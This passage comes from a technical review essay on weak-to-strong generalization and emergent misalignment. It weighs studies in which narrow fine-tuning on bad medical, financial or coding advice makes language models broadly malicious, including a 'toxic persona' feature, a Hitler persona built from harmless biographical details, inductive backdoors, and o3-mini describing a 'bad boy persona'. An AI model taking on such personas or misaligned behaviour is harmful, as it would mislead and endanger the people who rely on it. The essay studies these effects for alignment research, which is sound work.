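Here μ measures how sharply the loss curves around the truth, and φ is the most that the supervisor's errors can change the average gradient. The pull towards the truth is positive whenever *r* is greater than φ/μ. If μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, the pull lasts until the student is within 0.2 of *v*\*, or about 11°. Closer than that, the proof doesn't guarantee progress.

After *T* steps, the expected squared distance from the truth is at most

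*q*(2 − 2τ) + (1 − *q*)(7δ*G*/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

plus a term that vanishes in high dimensions. The threshold τ is the overlap with *v*\* at the edge of the region, δ sets the step size, *G* bounds the noise in the gradients, and *q* shrinks from 1 towards 0 as training continues. Smaller steps reduce the first part of the final bracket. They do nothing about the second part, 2φ²/μ², which comes from the supervisor's bias and remains however long training lasts.

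The proof covers starting angles of only 0.6° to 6.1° in the paper's three worked examples. In simulations the region extended to about 50°, which would include the 44° start above, though the proof does not cover it.

### How much of the gain the theorem explains

The theorem can't show that the student ends up closer to the truth than a supervisor inside the region. A student that adopted the supervisor's direction would fit the weak labels perfectly, so the average gradient is zero at that direction. The formula for the pull then implies that such a supervisor is at most φ/μ from the truth, a squared distance of at most φ²/μ². The bound on the student's final squared distance is never below 2φ²/μ².

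If the supervisor is outside the region, the student ends up closer to the truth than the supervisor, but it was already closer at the start. Pretraining created this lead, and the theorem shows that training on weak labels doesn't erase it. This fits the idea that the student's own concepts produce the gain, but it gives the labels little role beyond choosing between *v* and its opposite.

The labels played a larger role in one of the simulations. The supervisor's overlap with the truth was 0.5, and a student that started at ρ = 0.4 still overtook it with a suitable learning rate. Simple averaging may be part of the reason. If two directions have overlaps of 0.4 and 0.5 with the truth and their errors are unrelated, the direction halfway between them has an overlap of 0.58. A student learning to imitate its supervisor can therefore pass through a better answer than either of them started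 with. How much this helps depends on the pattern of the supervisor's errors. Averaging also explains why training can go on too long, and in the longer simulations the student's error did slowly drift back towards the supervisor's.

Labels play a larger role in Awano and Suzuki's model, since training has to find the right direction within a known subspace. But up to logarithmic factors, their guarantee also never takes the student's alignment error on the target feature below the supervisor's. The student instead benefits by learning the feature from fewer examples and keeping its other abilities. In their model, standard fine-tuning on the true target damages features that resemble the target, whereas the weak-to-strong procedure largely preserves them. The two procedures also train on different inputs, so this isn't a benefit of worse labels.

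Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical work obtains weak-to-strong gains without pretraining, for instance in random-feature networks trained with early stopping. They claim only that pretraining is necessary in practice for large language models to show these gains.

### Hundreds of checkpoints

To test this claim, Yao and colleagues used 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models. From each checkpoint, they trained a student for one pass over 4,000 weak labels from a smaller supervisor, such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B. One task was to predict which of two answers people would find more helpful, and the other was to predict which of two answers was less harmful. They repeated each run with five random seeds.

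Students trained from early checkpoints did badly, and weak-to-strong generalization was essentially absent in the first 15 or so Pythia checkpoints. Accuracy then rose past the supervisor's and levelled off, with continued fluctuations. The pattern was similar for both models and both tasks. Yao and colleagues call the onset a phase transition, but they also describe accuracy as improving progressively, so the rise may have been fast but continuous. Either way, the same procedure fails on a barely pretrained model and works on later checkpoints, so the labels can't be producing the gain by themselves.

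They also trained linear probes on each checkpoint's final-layer activations, using true labels. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy rose along with the accuracy of the weakly supervised students. The table shows the share of variation (R²) in student accuracy associated with probe accuracy and with evaluation loss, a standard measure of pretraining progress.

| Model and task | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
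|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is a substantially better predictor than evaluation loss. That's clearly true for Pythia, but for OLMo it depends on the task and the statistic. Evaluation loss does marginally better on helpfulness in the table and has the stronger rank correlation on harmlessness (0.47 against 0.39, ignoring sign).

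I would be careful even with the 0.90 correlation, because almost everything about a language model improves early in pretraining, and two measures can rise together without one causing the other. A correlation among the later checkpoints, where both measures fluctuate around a plateau, would be more convincing. The set-up may also have produced some of the correlation. The paper reports accuracy from a linear layer on top of a frozen model, though elsewhere it describes fine-tuning the checkpoints. If the model stayed frozen, the student was itself a linear probe trained on weak labels, so I would expect its accuracy to follow that of a probe trained on true labels.

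### When the dominant direction is the wrong one

The dominant direction, *v*, is whatever varies most in the pretraining data, and the theorem doesn't ensure that it matches *v*\*, the concept the supervisor is trying to teach. When ρ is low, the student starts near the wrong concept and is no longer guaranteed to reach the intended one, though the theorem doesn't imply that it will settle on the dominant concept instead. In simulations with ρ = 0.1, students failed no matter how clearly the dominant direction stood out.

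Canavan and colleagues tested this situation with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and made a randomly chosen solution in each pair stand out. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed with that solution. In others, it had extra punctuation or was in a different tense. They tried a range of methods that use no task labels, and performance dropped most for the distractions they considered most salient.

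They also used political statements that the model could sort by factual accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even when prompted about accuracy. On comments from a news site, the methods similarly tended to pick up toxicity instead of other features. One of the methods picks the direction along which the model's activations vary most between "yes" and "no" versions of the same question, which is very close to how Yao and colleagues model pretraining.

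Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks make elicitation look easier than it is, because they often contain nothing more salient than the truth. This concern also applies to the language tasks in the weak-to-strong experiments. But their tests did not use a weak supervisor, and a few thousand labels for factual accuracy might well have been enough to steer the model away from politics.

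The intended direction could also be harmful, as in the proof by Somerstep and colleagues. Yao and colleagues briefly mention that a malicious supervisor might amplify undesirable behaviour, but they didn't test this. All their language-model experiments used labels for helpfulness or harmlessness.

In their model, harm and harmlessness would also be equally easy to elicit if they were opposite ends of one direction. Reversing every label would train the student toward the opposite end, with the same guarantee. That still doesn't explain why harm spreads from one subject to others.

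## The case from narrow harmful training: general harm is easier to learn than specific harm

If harm spreads between subjects because the model already has a broad concept of it, the model should learn to be harmful in every subject more easily than in only one. Testing this requires a model that has learned to be harmful in only one subject, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely produces. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues built such a model and compared it with one that had become harmful in general.

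### Building a narrowly harmful model

The team replaced insecure code with bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance. GPT-4o wrote ordinary questions on a subject, then a correct and a subtly wrong answer to each. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

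Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't confine the harm to medicine. The team succeeded only by penalizing changes in behaviour elsewhere. They measured the changes with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart. The new training objective was

loss = (loss on bad medical advice) + λ · (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects)

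where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the second term, GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as similar ones in subjects such as finance, with both correct and incorrect answers. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

With a weak penalty, some models looked narrow but became broadly misaligned when the team scaled up the changes from fine-tuning, so they had learned the broad behaviour, but too weakly for it to show. Stronger penalties prevented this, and the team used only models trained with them in its comparisons.

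### Three comparisons

The team compared broad and narrow versions of three kinds of fine-tuning. The simplest used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. The other two used low-rank adapters (rank 1 and rank 32), which add small trainable matrices to the model's frozen weights.

The first comparison measured efficiency, or how much a change of a given size reduces the loss on bad medical advice. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the broad solutions.

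For stability, the team added noise to each solution *x*:

*x*′ = √(1 − ε²) · *x* + ε · *y*

Here *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*, and ε sets how much noise to add. At ε = 0.1 the solution keeps 99.5% of its original strength, and at ε = 0.5 it keeps about 87%. The narrow solutions got worse faster than the broad ones in every set-up. The narrow solutions also became broad when the team removed the KL penalty and continued training.

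In the third comparison, which used pretraining text, the broad solution altered the model's predictions more than the narrow one did for a change of the same size. The team suggests that fine-tuning favours directions that already strongly affect the model's ordinary predictions.

Some of these results follow from how the team made the narrow model. It had to fit the bad advice and satisfy a penalty, so we would expect a model that only had to fit the bad advice to reach a lower loss. The penalty also discouraged changes outside medicine, and most pretraining text is not about medicine. The noise test may depend on the first comparison, because a larger solution receives more noise if *y* is the same size as *x*, as the formula implies.

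But the unpenalized model became harmful in general even though nothing in the set-up prevented it from learning the narrow rule. The broad solution also changed predictions on medical questions, where the penalty did not apply, about twice as much as the narrow one did. The team acknowledges that its measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that it has not tested whether they predict generalization in advance, and that it ran no pretraining experiments.

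### Why the broad rule might fit better

One possible reason is that a narrow rule needs a gate, a test for whether the question is medical. Suppose a broadly harmful model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 every time. A narrow model does the same when its gate works, but 5% of the time the gate misses a medical question and the probability falls to 0.001. These numbers are invented. The average losses are

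broad: −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51

narrow: 0.95 · (−ln 0.6) + 0.05 · (−ln 0.001) ≈ 0.83

A few confident mistakes are enough to make the narrow model perform much worse than the general one. Language models are good at recognizing medical questions, so a 5% failure rate may be an overestimate, but some questions are borderline. Jaw pain, for example, might be a medical or a dental problem.

This changes the Bayesian explanation of emergent misalignment, in which the two concepts differed only in their priors. If the broad concept fits the data better, each example raises its probability relative to the narrow one, so it could become the more probable concept without a higher prior. Salience may still explain why the model has no reliable gate for harm, but the lower training loss isn't by itself evidence that the broad concept was more salient before training.

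### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

If different narrow datasets bring out the same concept, they should change the model in similar ways. The team looked for this common change by subtracting the model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the resulting misalignment direction is a list of 5,120 numbers.

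Adding the direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned. The team also tried ablation, which removes whatever part of an activation *h* lies along the direction. If *v* is the direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

This made misaligned models behave better, including models trained on different datasets from the one that supplied the direction. Directions from different misaligned models had a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas two random directions in 5,120 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.01.

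Some similarity between the directions is expected, since each separates villainous text from ordinary text and the models gave similar kinds of villainous answers. The ablation result is better evidence because it shows that the models depend on a common direction to produce those answers. It doesn't show that every case of emergent misalignment uses this direction, and some later evidence suggests that the direction doesn't always transfer.

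### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the concept in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, in this case 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They trained the autoencoder on activations from pretraining text because they expected the features that matter for generalization to form during pretraining. They then narrowed down the features in three steps.

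1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on various kinds of bad advice and code, then measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original model towards each candidate and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the misaligned models away from these features reduced their misalignment.

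The most powerful was a feature they named the toxic persona. To interpret it, they searched a large body of internet text for passages that activated it strongly. The examples OpenAI published include wartime transcripts of German airmen joking about firing on a crowd, a scheming character in Harry Potter fan fiction, and a man boasting of a foolproof system for seducing women. Most of the top passages were quotations from morally questionable characters, which is why the researchers call the feature a persona.

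Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without any harmful fine-tuning. Subtracting it from the insecure-code model almost eliminated the misalignment, but subtraction was less effective on a model trained to give bad legal information. The increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others the researchers examined. The activity also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the researchers' tests found no misaligned answers at that level.

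An autoencoder trained on pretraining text is good at finding features that already existed but might miss one that fine-tuning created, so the search was biased towards the expected answer. Even so, the steering experiment shows that GPT-4o could already produce this behaviour before it was fine-tuned on bad advice.

Wang and colleagues found further evidence using reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers in a narrow subject, and it too became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so the model probably did not learn a whole malicious character from the rewards.

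### More than one harmful concept

The toxic persona doesn't explain all of the misalignment. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Steering towards the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering towards a sarcasm feature did. Each training dataset produced a different mixture of bad behaviours, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of a single feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* captures this variety by measuring eight misaligned behaviours separately, and it compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

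Fine-tuning may weaken good features as well as strengthen bad ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that can restore good behaviour when researchers adjust them in a misaligned model. Adjusting many of these features in the opposite direction misaligns the original model only to a limited extent, so they seem to protect against misalignment more than they cause it. "General harmfulness" is therefore a convenient name for several changes that tend to occur together.

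The source of the errors seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes, including incorrect mathematics answers and vulnerable code from public repositories. After they excluded incoherent checkpoints, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Artificially generated incorrect mathematics answers did cause emergent misalignment.

The datasets differed in other ways, but this is roughly what the one-mechanism view should predict, since an honest mistake is weak evidence of malice. The same reasoning may also help explain why a student can train on thousands of a weak supervisor's errors without becoming hostile, because those errors come from a model trained to answer correctly.

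### A small set of shared weights

Features describe a model's activations. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for a shared basis in the weights instead. They first needed to know which weights support bad advice, so they estimated how much setting each weight *W* to zero would change the loss on a bad answer:

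importance of *W* = *W* · (gradient of the loss with respect to *W*)

A negative score means that removing the weight would make the bad answer less likely. They selected the weights with the most negative scores, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining selected weights to zero. This removed at most about 0.01% of the model's weights. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice only after this step.

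The pruned models learned the narrow behaviour as well as the unpruned ones, even on the examples the team used to choose which weights to prune. But they gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. In one example, a user told a model trained on risky financial advice that they were bored. The unpruned version suggested street racing, while the pruned version suggested daydreaming about big life changes.

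This pattern held for three models, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, and for bad advice on medicine, extreme sports and finance. In most cases, pruning the weights chosen using one subject also reduced the misalignment from training on another. Removing random weights of similar size had no such effect. In one model, the pruning also noticeably damaged coding ability.

This result avoids one weakness of the KL comparison. The pruned models were trained without a penalty for changing their behaviour elsewhere, yet they learned a much narrower behaviour. Models can apparently learn narrow harm easily enough once a small set of shared weights is removed, so those weights seem to make training more likely to produce general harm.

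To test whether the same weights let a model comply with harmful requests, such as a request for malware, the team also pruned the weights behind that compliance. This reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less, so Orgad and colleagues treat compliance and emergent misalignment as distinct problems. Their ICML 2026 abstract, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, makes the stronger claim that the compact organization of harm-generating weights explains emergent misalignment. The experiments in the longer paper support a shared basis for emergent misalignment, but not a single set of weights behind every kind of bad behaviour.

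The experiments also don't settle the role of pretraining. All three models had already been through assistant training, which Orgad and colleagues found makes the weights for harmful compliance easier to separate from the rest. Assistant training might do the same for the weights behind emergent misalignment.

### Overlapping features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that bad advice and general malice share weights or directions because their features lie close together in the model. A language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles. This overlap is called superposition. Features that often occur together in the training text tend to point in similar directions.

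Suppose that fine-tuning pushes the activations by an amount α along the direction *d*ᵢₙₛ for insecure code. The activity of any other feature *j*, with direction *dⱼ*, then changes by approximately

Δ*fⱼ* = α (*dⱼ* · *d*ᵢₙₛ)

A toxic feature with an overlap of 0.2 would receive a fifth of the push. In five open models, Minegishi and colleagues used autoencoders to find the features most associated with insecure code, secure code and toxic text. They then measured how close each group of code features was to the toxic ones and counted the models' misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

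| Model | Similarity to toxic features: insecure code | Similarity to toxic features: secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

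Insecure code is more similar to toxic text than secure code is in every model, and within the Gemma family, models with lower similarity also gave fewer misaligned answers. But something besides similarity must also matter, because Llama has the highest similarity and gave only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss has much lower similarity and gave 81. In the smallest Gemma model, secure code produced more than half as many misaligned answers as insecure code, though it was less than a quarter as similar to toxic text.

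The team also filtered a mixture of secure and insecure code by its closeness to the toxic features. Removing the closest half reduced misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Removing half at random left 84, and filtering with a language model as judge left 59, so the geometric method was barely better than the judge. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and that they have not tested the effect of moving features closer together or further apart.

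Their account supports the idea that structure already in the model determines how harm spreads. But it doesn't require the model to select between a broad concept and a narrow one, so it is closer to Nadaf's accumulation account, in which broad harm is a side effect, than to his inference account.

### Broad lessons from harmless data

If emergent misalignment is one case of a wider effect, harmless narrow data should also change behaviour broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, and cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

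As with insecure code, the training data fitted both a narrow rule about bird names and a broad one about the period, and the broad rule affected the model's answers on other subjects. In another experiment, a model was trained on 90 biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and didn't identify him on its own, but the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. So harmless training examples can cause broad misalignment if together they point to a harmful character the model already knows.

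Minegishi and colleagues discuss two earlier findings of the same kind. After training on examples in which the bold choice always won, models described themselves as bold. In research on subliminal learning, a model instructed to prefer owls generated lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

The first finding fits concept selection quite well. The owl result fits less well, because a list of numbers is not obviously evidence of a fondness for owls. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the numbers and the owls may be close together in the model's feature space, which would make the effect another case of spillover. Harmless data can therefore have broad effects, perhaps for more than one reason.

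### Why didn't good advice keep the harm narrow?

Soligo and colleagues found that their model still became broadly misaligned when only one-sixth of the training data was bad medical advice and the rest was good advice on other subjects. Simple Bayesian updating implies that the good advice should quickly rule out the hypothesis "harmful everywhere". The misaligned answers disappeared only once the researchers diluted the bad advice to about 1 part in 12, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

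The failure is large. With one-sixth bad data, the best a model can do without a gate is to give bad advice one-sixth of the time on every subject. Compared with a perfect gate, this costs

−(1/6) ln(1/6) − (5/6) ln(5/6) ≈ 0.45 nats per example

The narrow concept gains about 2,700 nats over 6,000 examples. Even if each example had only 1% of the effect of a full Bayesian update, the gain would be 27 nats, enough to overcome prior odds of about 500 billion to one. The imperfect gate described earlier doesn't solve the problem, because in a mixture even a fairly reliable gate should beat having none.

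The narrow behaviour was available to the model, though harder to reach. If "harmful only in medicine" weren't a latent concept, its prior would be zero and no amount of evidence could select it. Training could then only make the model's general harmfulness stronger or weaker, which would explain why dilution reduced both kinds of bad advice together. However, the team also produced a narrow model with a steering vector. The same vector is added for every question, so it can't contain a test for medicine. The later layers must have responded to it differently on medical questions, using distinctions that the model already had.

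The KL penalty prevented misaligned answers to the general questions, even though its examples also covered ordinary subjects such as finance. This weakens another reply, that the mixture might not have prevented harmful answers on more unusual subjects because good advice about money does little to determine what a model would do as ruler of the world.

The more convincing reply is that training on good financial advice changes the model very little at first, because the original model already gives such advice. These examples begin to matter once the bad medical advice has made the model worse at them. Gradient descent can then correct the model most quickly by weakening its general harmfulness, rather than by teaching it to limit the harm to medical questions. Zhang and colleagues found moderate-to-high overlap between activation changes on training questions and those on test questions,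 which is consistent with fine-tuning pushing the model in much the same direction on both.

The KL penalty gives a much stronger signal. It compares the probabilities of all possible next words, covers wrong answers as well as right ones, and had a weight of one million in the training of the most effective narrow steering vector. A few hundred good examples are also enough to suppress the misalignment if they come after the bad ones, when no bad data counteracts them.

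This reply preserves the idea that a broad concept has a head start, but it weakens the Bayesian version of that idea. Salience would then mean how quickly gradient descent can reach a concept, instead of how probable the concept was before training. The head start should eventually run out if training on the mixture continues, because the gate keeps its advantage on every new example.

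## The view that weak-to-strong gains come from the structure of label errors

A student can beat its supervisor without any existing concept of the truth, as long as it doesn't learn the supervisor's mistakes. If this explains most weak-to-strong gains, those gains have a different cause from emergent misalignment, where the model learns what is in its training data and generalizes beyond it.

The simplest reason a student might not learn its supervisor's mistakes is that random errors average out. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 30% of yes-or-no questions at random, and a student gives the same answer to a group of 25 questions that all have the same correct answer. The majority of the 25 labels will be correct about 98% of the time, so a student that follows the majority will nearly always be more accurate than its labels. With only five questions in the group, the majority will be correct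 about 84% of the time. The student needs enough data and a sensible way to group the questions, but it doesn't need to know any of the answers in advance.

Real supervisors make systematic mistakes. A small model that mislabels one question will probably mislabel similar ones in the same way, so averaging the labels preserves the mistake.

### Labels with equal accuracy and different errors

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters. They recorded the activations of a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family on a set of science questions. Their supervisors were linear probes that could use only some of the numbers in each activation. The student was a probe that could use all of them, so it could copy any of the supervisors exactly.

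The students were only slightly more accurate than these supervisors. On new questions, they agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned the errors too. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the correct labels until their accuracy matched each supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. When the researchers randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because averaging had removed the random errors and left the systematic ones.

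This is strong evidence for the error-structure view, because the questions, the activations and the label accuracy all stayed the same. The true answers were as easy to read from the activations when the student gained a lot as when it gained almost nothing.

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on six sets of labels with identical error rates. One set came from an ordinary weak model. For the others, they flipped the correct labels on

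- random examples
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct.

PGR varied greatly between the sets. Students trained on a weak model's labels often generalized well at first and then began to learn the errors. They learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest examples, which is an easy rule to pick up. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

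In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's label into every prompt as someone's opinion and then asked the student for its own answer. The student only had to repeat the opinion to match its training labels. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and in most cases the confidence loss didn't bring it back up. The students presumably had as much knowledge of the tasks as before, but they could match the labels very easily without using it.

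### The misfit bound

The theory of error structure often starts from an inequality known as the misfit bound:

student error ≤ teacher error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is the average disagreement between the student and its teacher, and ε is a remainder. If ε is small, the student's advantage over the teacher is at least roughly as large as the misfit.

For example, suppose we measure errors as squared distances and the student can represent the right answer. Suppose also that the teacher's error has two perpendicular parts, one of length 1 that the student can represent and one of length 2 that it can't. The teacher's squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. A student that fits the labels as closely as possible copies only the part it can represent, so its squared error is 1 and the misfit is 4. Here ε is zero, and the bound reduces to Pythagoras's theorem, 1 = 5 − 4.

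Early versions of the bound required the set of possible students to be convex, meaning that a mixture of two possible students is always another possible student. Neural network classifiers usually don't meet this requirement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* removes it and gives a formula for ε, which is zero when the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced it. This again involves averaging, but over possible teachers instead of similar questions. In one regression example, a large enough student approaches this average while still disagreeing with its actual teacher, which guarantees a gain.

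The formula for ε includes the student's distance from the truth, so calculating ε requires true labels. Disagreement alone can be misleading, as Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* with two situations that look identical to anyone without the true labels. The squared disagreement between one supervisor and its student is 1 in both. In one situation, the student's squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's, because the student left out part of the supervisor's error. In the other, it is 1 higher, because the student left out something the supervisor had right.

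### Neighbours and overlapping patterns

The misfit bound doesn't explain why a student would fail to fit the teacher's errors in particular. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a reason that doesn't depend on random noise, since the teacher in its set-up gives the same wrong label to the same input every time. Many mislabelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. If the student tends to give neighbours the same answer, it can't copy a mistake without also getting many of the correctly labelled neighbours wrong. Lang and colleagues call this neighbour structure "expansion" and prove that enough of it lets the student correct its teacher.

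They tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. It gave no label when the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers.

| Reviews | Error of the rule | Error of the student (worst of five runs) |
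|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 11% | 4% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 33% | 35% |
| Negative, not labelled | no label | 16% |
| Positive, not labelled | no label | 29% |

The student corrected the rule on negative reviews but not on positive ones. This matches the theory, since measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and only 0.50 for positive ones. The test was small, with one dataset and a very simple teacher, but the researchers measured expansion rather than assuming it.

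*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) attributes the gain to overlap between easy patterns, which a weak model can learn, and hard patterns, which only a stronger model can learn. When an example contains both, the supervisor uses the easy pattern to label it correctly. The student can then learn the hard pattern from those labels and apply it to examples that lack the easy one.

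Suppose a supervisor recognizes dogs only by their faces. The training set contains 40 pictures of dogs with visible tails, and 30 of these also show the face. The supervisor labels those 30 correctly and guesses on the other ten, getting five right. Tails therefore appear with the label "dog" in 35 of the 40 pictures, which is enough for a student that can recognize tails to learn that they indicate dogs. These numbers are invented, but *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that something similar happens in a small convolutional network, a type of network often used to process images.

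Their student starts from random weights, so it learns the hard pattern only during weak-to-strong training. With abundant data, its error on new examples falls almost to zero while it still disagrees with some of the weak labels. If training continues until it matches every label, its error rises back close to the supervisor's. With scarce data, the student can fit all its labels and still generalize well, but only if the dataset isn't too small. The proof also needs enough examples that contain both patterns.

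### Gains without pretraining

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by removing pretraining and most of the learning. A random-feature network has two layers, and the bottom layer's weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the top layer. The strong student has many more units than the weak teacher. Without pretraining, neither network has any latent concepts, yet the student can still become more accurate than its teacher.

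Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out how this happens when the student is infinitely wide. The teacher trains on the true answers and makes errors only because it is too small. The student starts with an output of zero and trains on the teacher's predictions. We can divide those predictions into components that the student learns at different speeds. After training for time *t*, it has learned this share of a component with speed ψ:

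1 − e^(−ψ*t*)

At *t* = 5, the student has learned 99% of a component with speed 1, but only 5% of a component with speed 0.01. The teacher's errors spread over many slow components. If the target consists of fast components, a student that stops training at the right time learns most of the target and very little of the error. If training continues forever, the student reproduces the teacher.

Early stopping can't remove all the error. Set the squared size of a simple target to 1 and suppose the teacher's squared error is 0.10. By Oliveira and Paquette's formulas, 0.09 of this is scatter that a student can mostly avoid if its training stops at the right time. The other 0.01 comes from the teacher's version of the target being too small, which the student can't detect. The student's error therefore can't fall below the square of the teacher's error, 0.10² = 0.01. Medvedev and colleagues had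 proved a similar limit. Oliveira and Paquette show that the student can reach this order of improvement on simple targets, though their result for the standard ReLU network assumes that its random features behave like Gaussian ones. Their simulations agree closely with the formulas.

The stopping time can be hard to choose in practice because its formula uses the complexity of the target and the size of the teacher's error, which a developer with only weak labels may not know. If a target mixes simple and complex parts, those parts can also require incompatible stopping times, and then the student gains less.

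Other theoretical results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that gains without pretraining also occur in other set-ups. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* reports gains large enough to change the scaling law for the student's error. *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* finds that a student classifier can succeed under some conditions even when the weak labels become almost as bad as random guesses. This doesn't contradict the limit in random-feature networks, because a faint signal that causes a large squared error can still put a classifier's answer on the right side of a threshold.

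### Error structure as salience from the other side

The one-mechanism view can plausibly account for much of this, because whether a student can imitate an error depends on the student's features as well as on the error. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", copy the rule perfectly and learn nothing else. The SentenceBERT student had the same labels but represented reviews in a way that made the rule hard to copy. An error that is hard to imitate may therefore just be one for which the student has no salient concept.

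Li and Cai give this reply a mathematical form. They show that a supervisor's value depends on its errors after they have passed through the student's learning process. One of their examples compares two cases. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest part of the supervisors' error lies within what the student can represent. The result covers only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as linear probes with fixed training settings, so it doesn't apply to full fine-tuning of a language model.

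The reply works well for the experiment with the label in the prompt. On the error-structure view, the gain was lost because the supervisor's mistakes had become perfectly predictable, while on the one-mechanism view it was lost because "repeat the opinion in the prompt" had become far more salient than the true answer. Both views predict this result, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

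The probe experiment is harder to reconcile with the one-mechanism view, but the two are compatible. The salience of the truth didn't change, so under this view the different results would have to come from the presence or absence of a rival concept. That explanation fits the definition of salience, but it means that predicting a student's gain requires measuring how well the student represents both the truth and its supervisor's errors.

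The reply does not account for the random-feature results. The student models in those results learn some components faster than others, and one could call this salience. But on the one-mechanism view, salience comes from pretraining, whereas these differences in learning speed come from the network's architecture. If salience includes every such difference, the view claims little more than that models learn some things more easily than others.

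These results show that weak-to-strong gains can occur without a latent concept, but they don't show that this happens in language models. The theorems concern small or highly simplified networks, and Yao and colleagues found almost no gain in barely pretrained language models. Averaging also works only if the student groups examples in a useful way, which large language models probably learn to do in pretraining. In the most plausible account of their gains, which combines the two views, pretraining supplies the useful features and the structure of the errors determines how much of the supervisor's bias the student also learns.

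### Why averaging can't explain emergent misalignment

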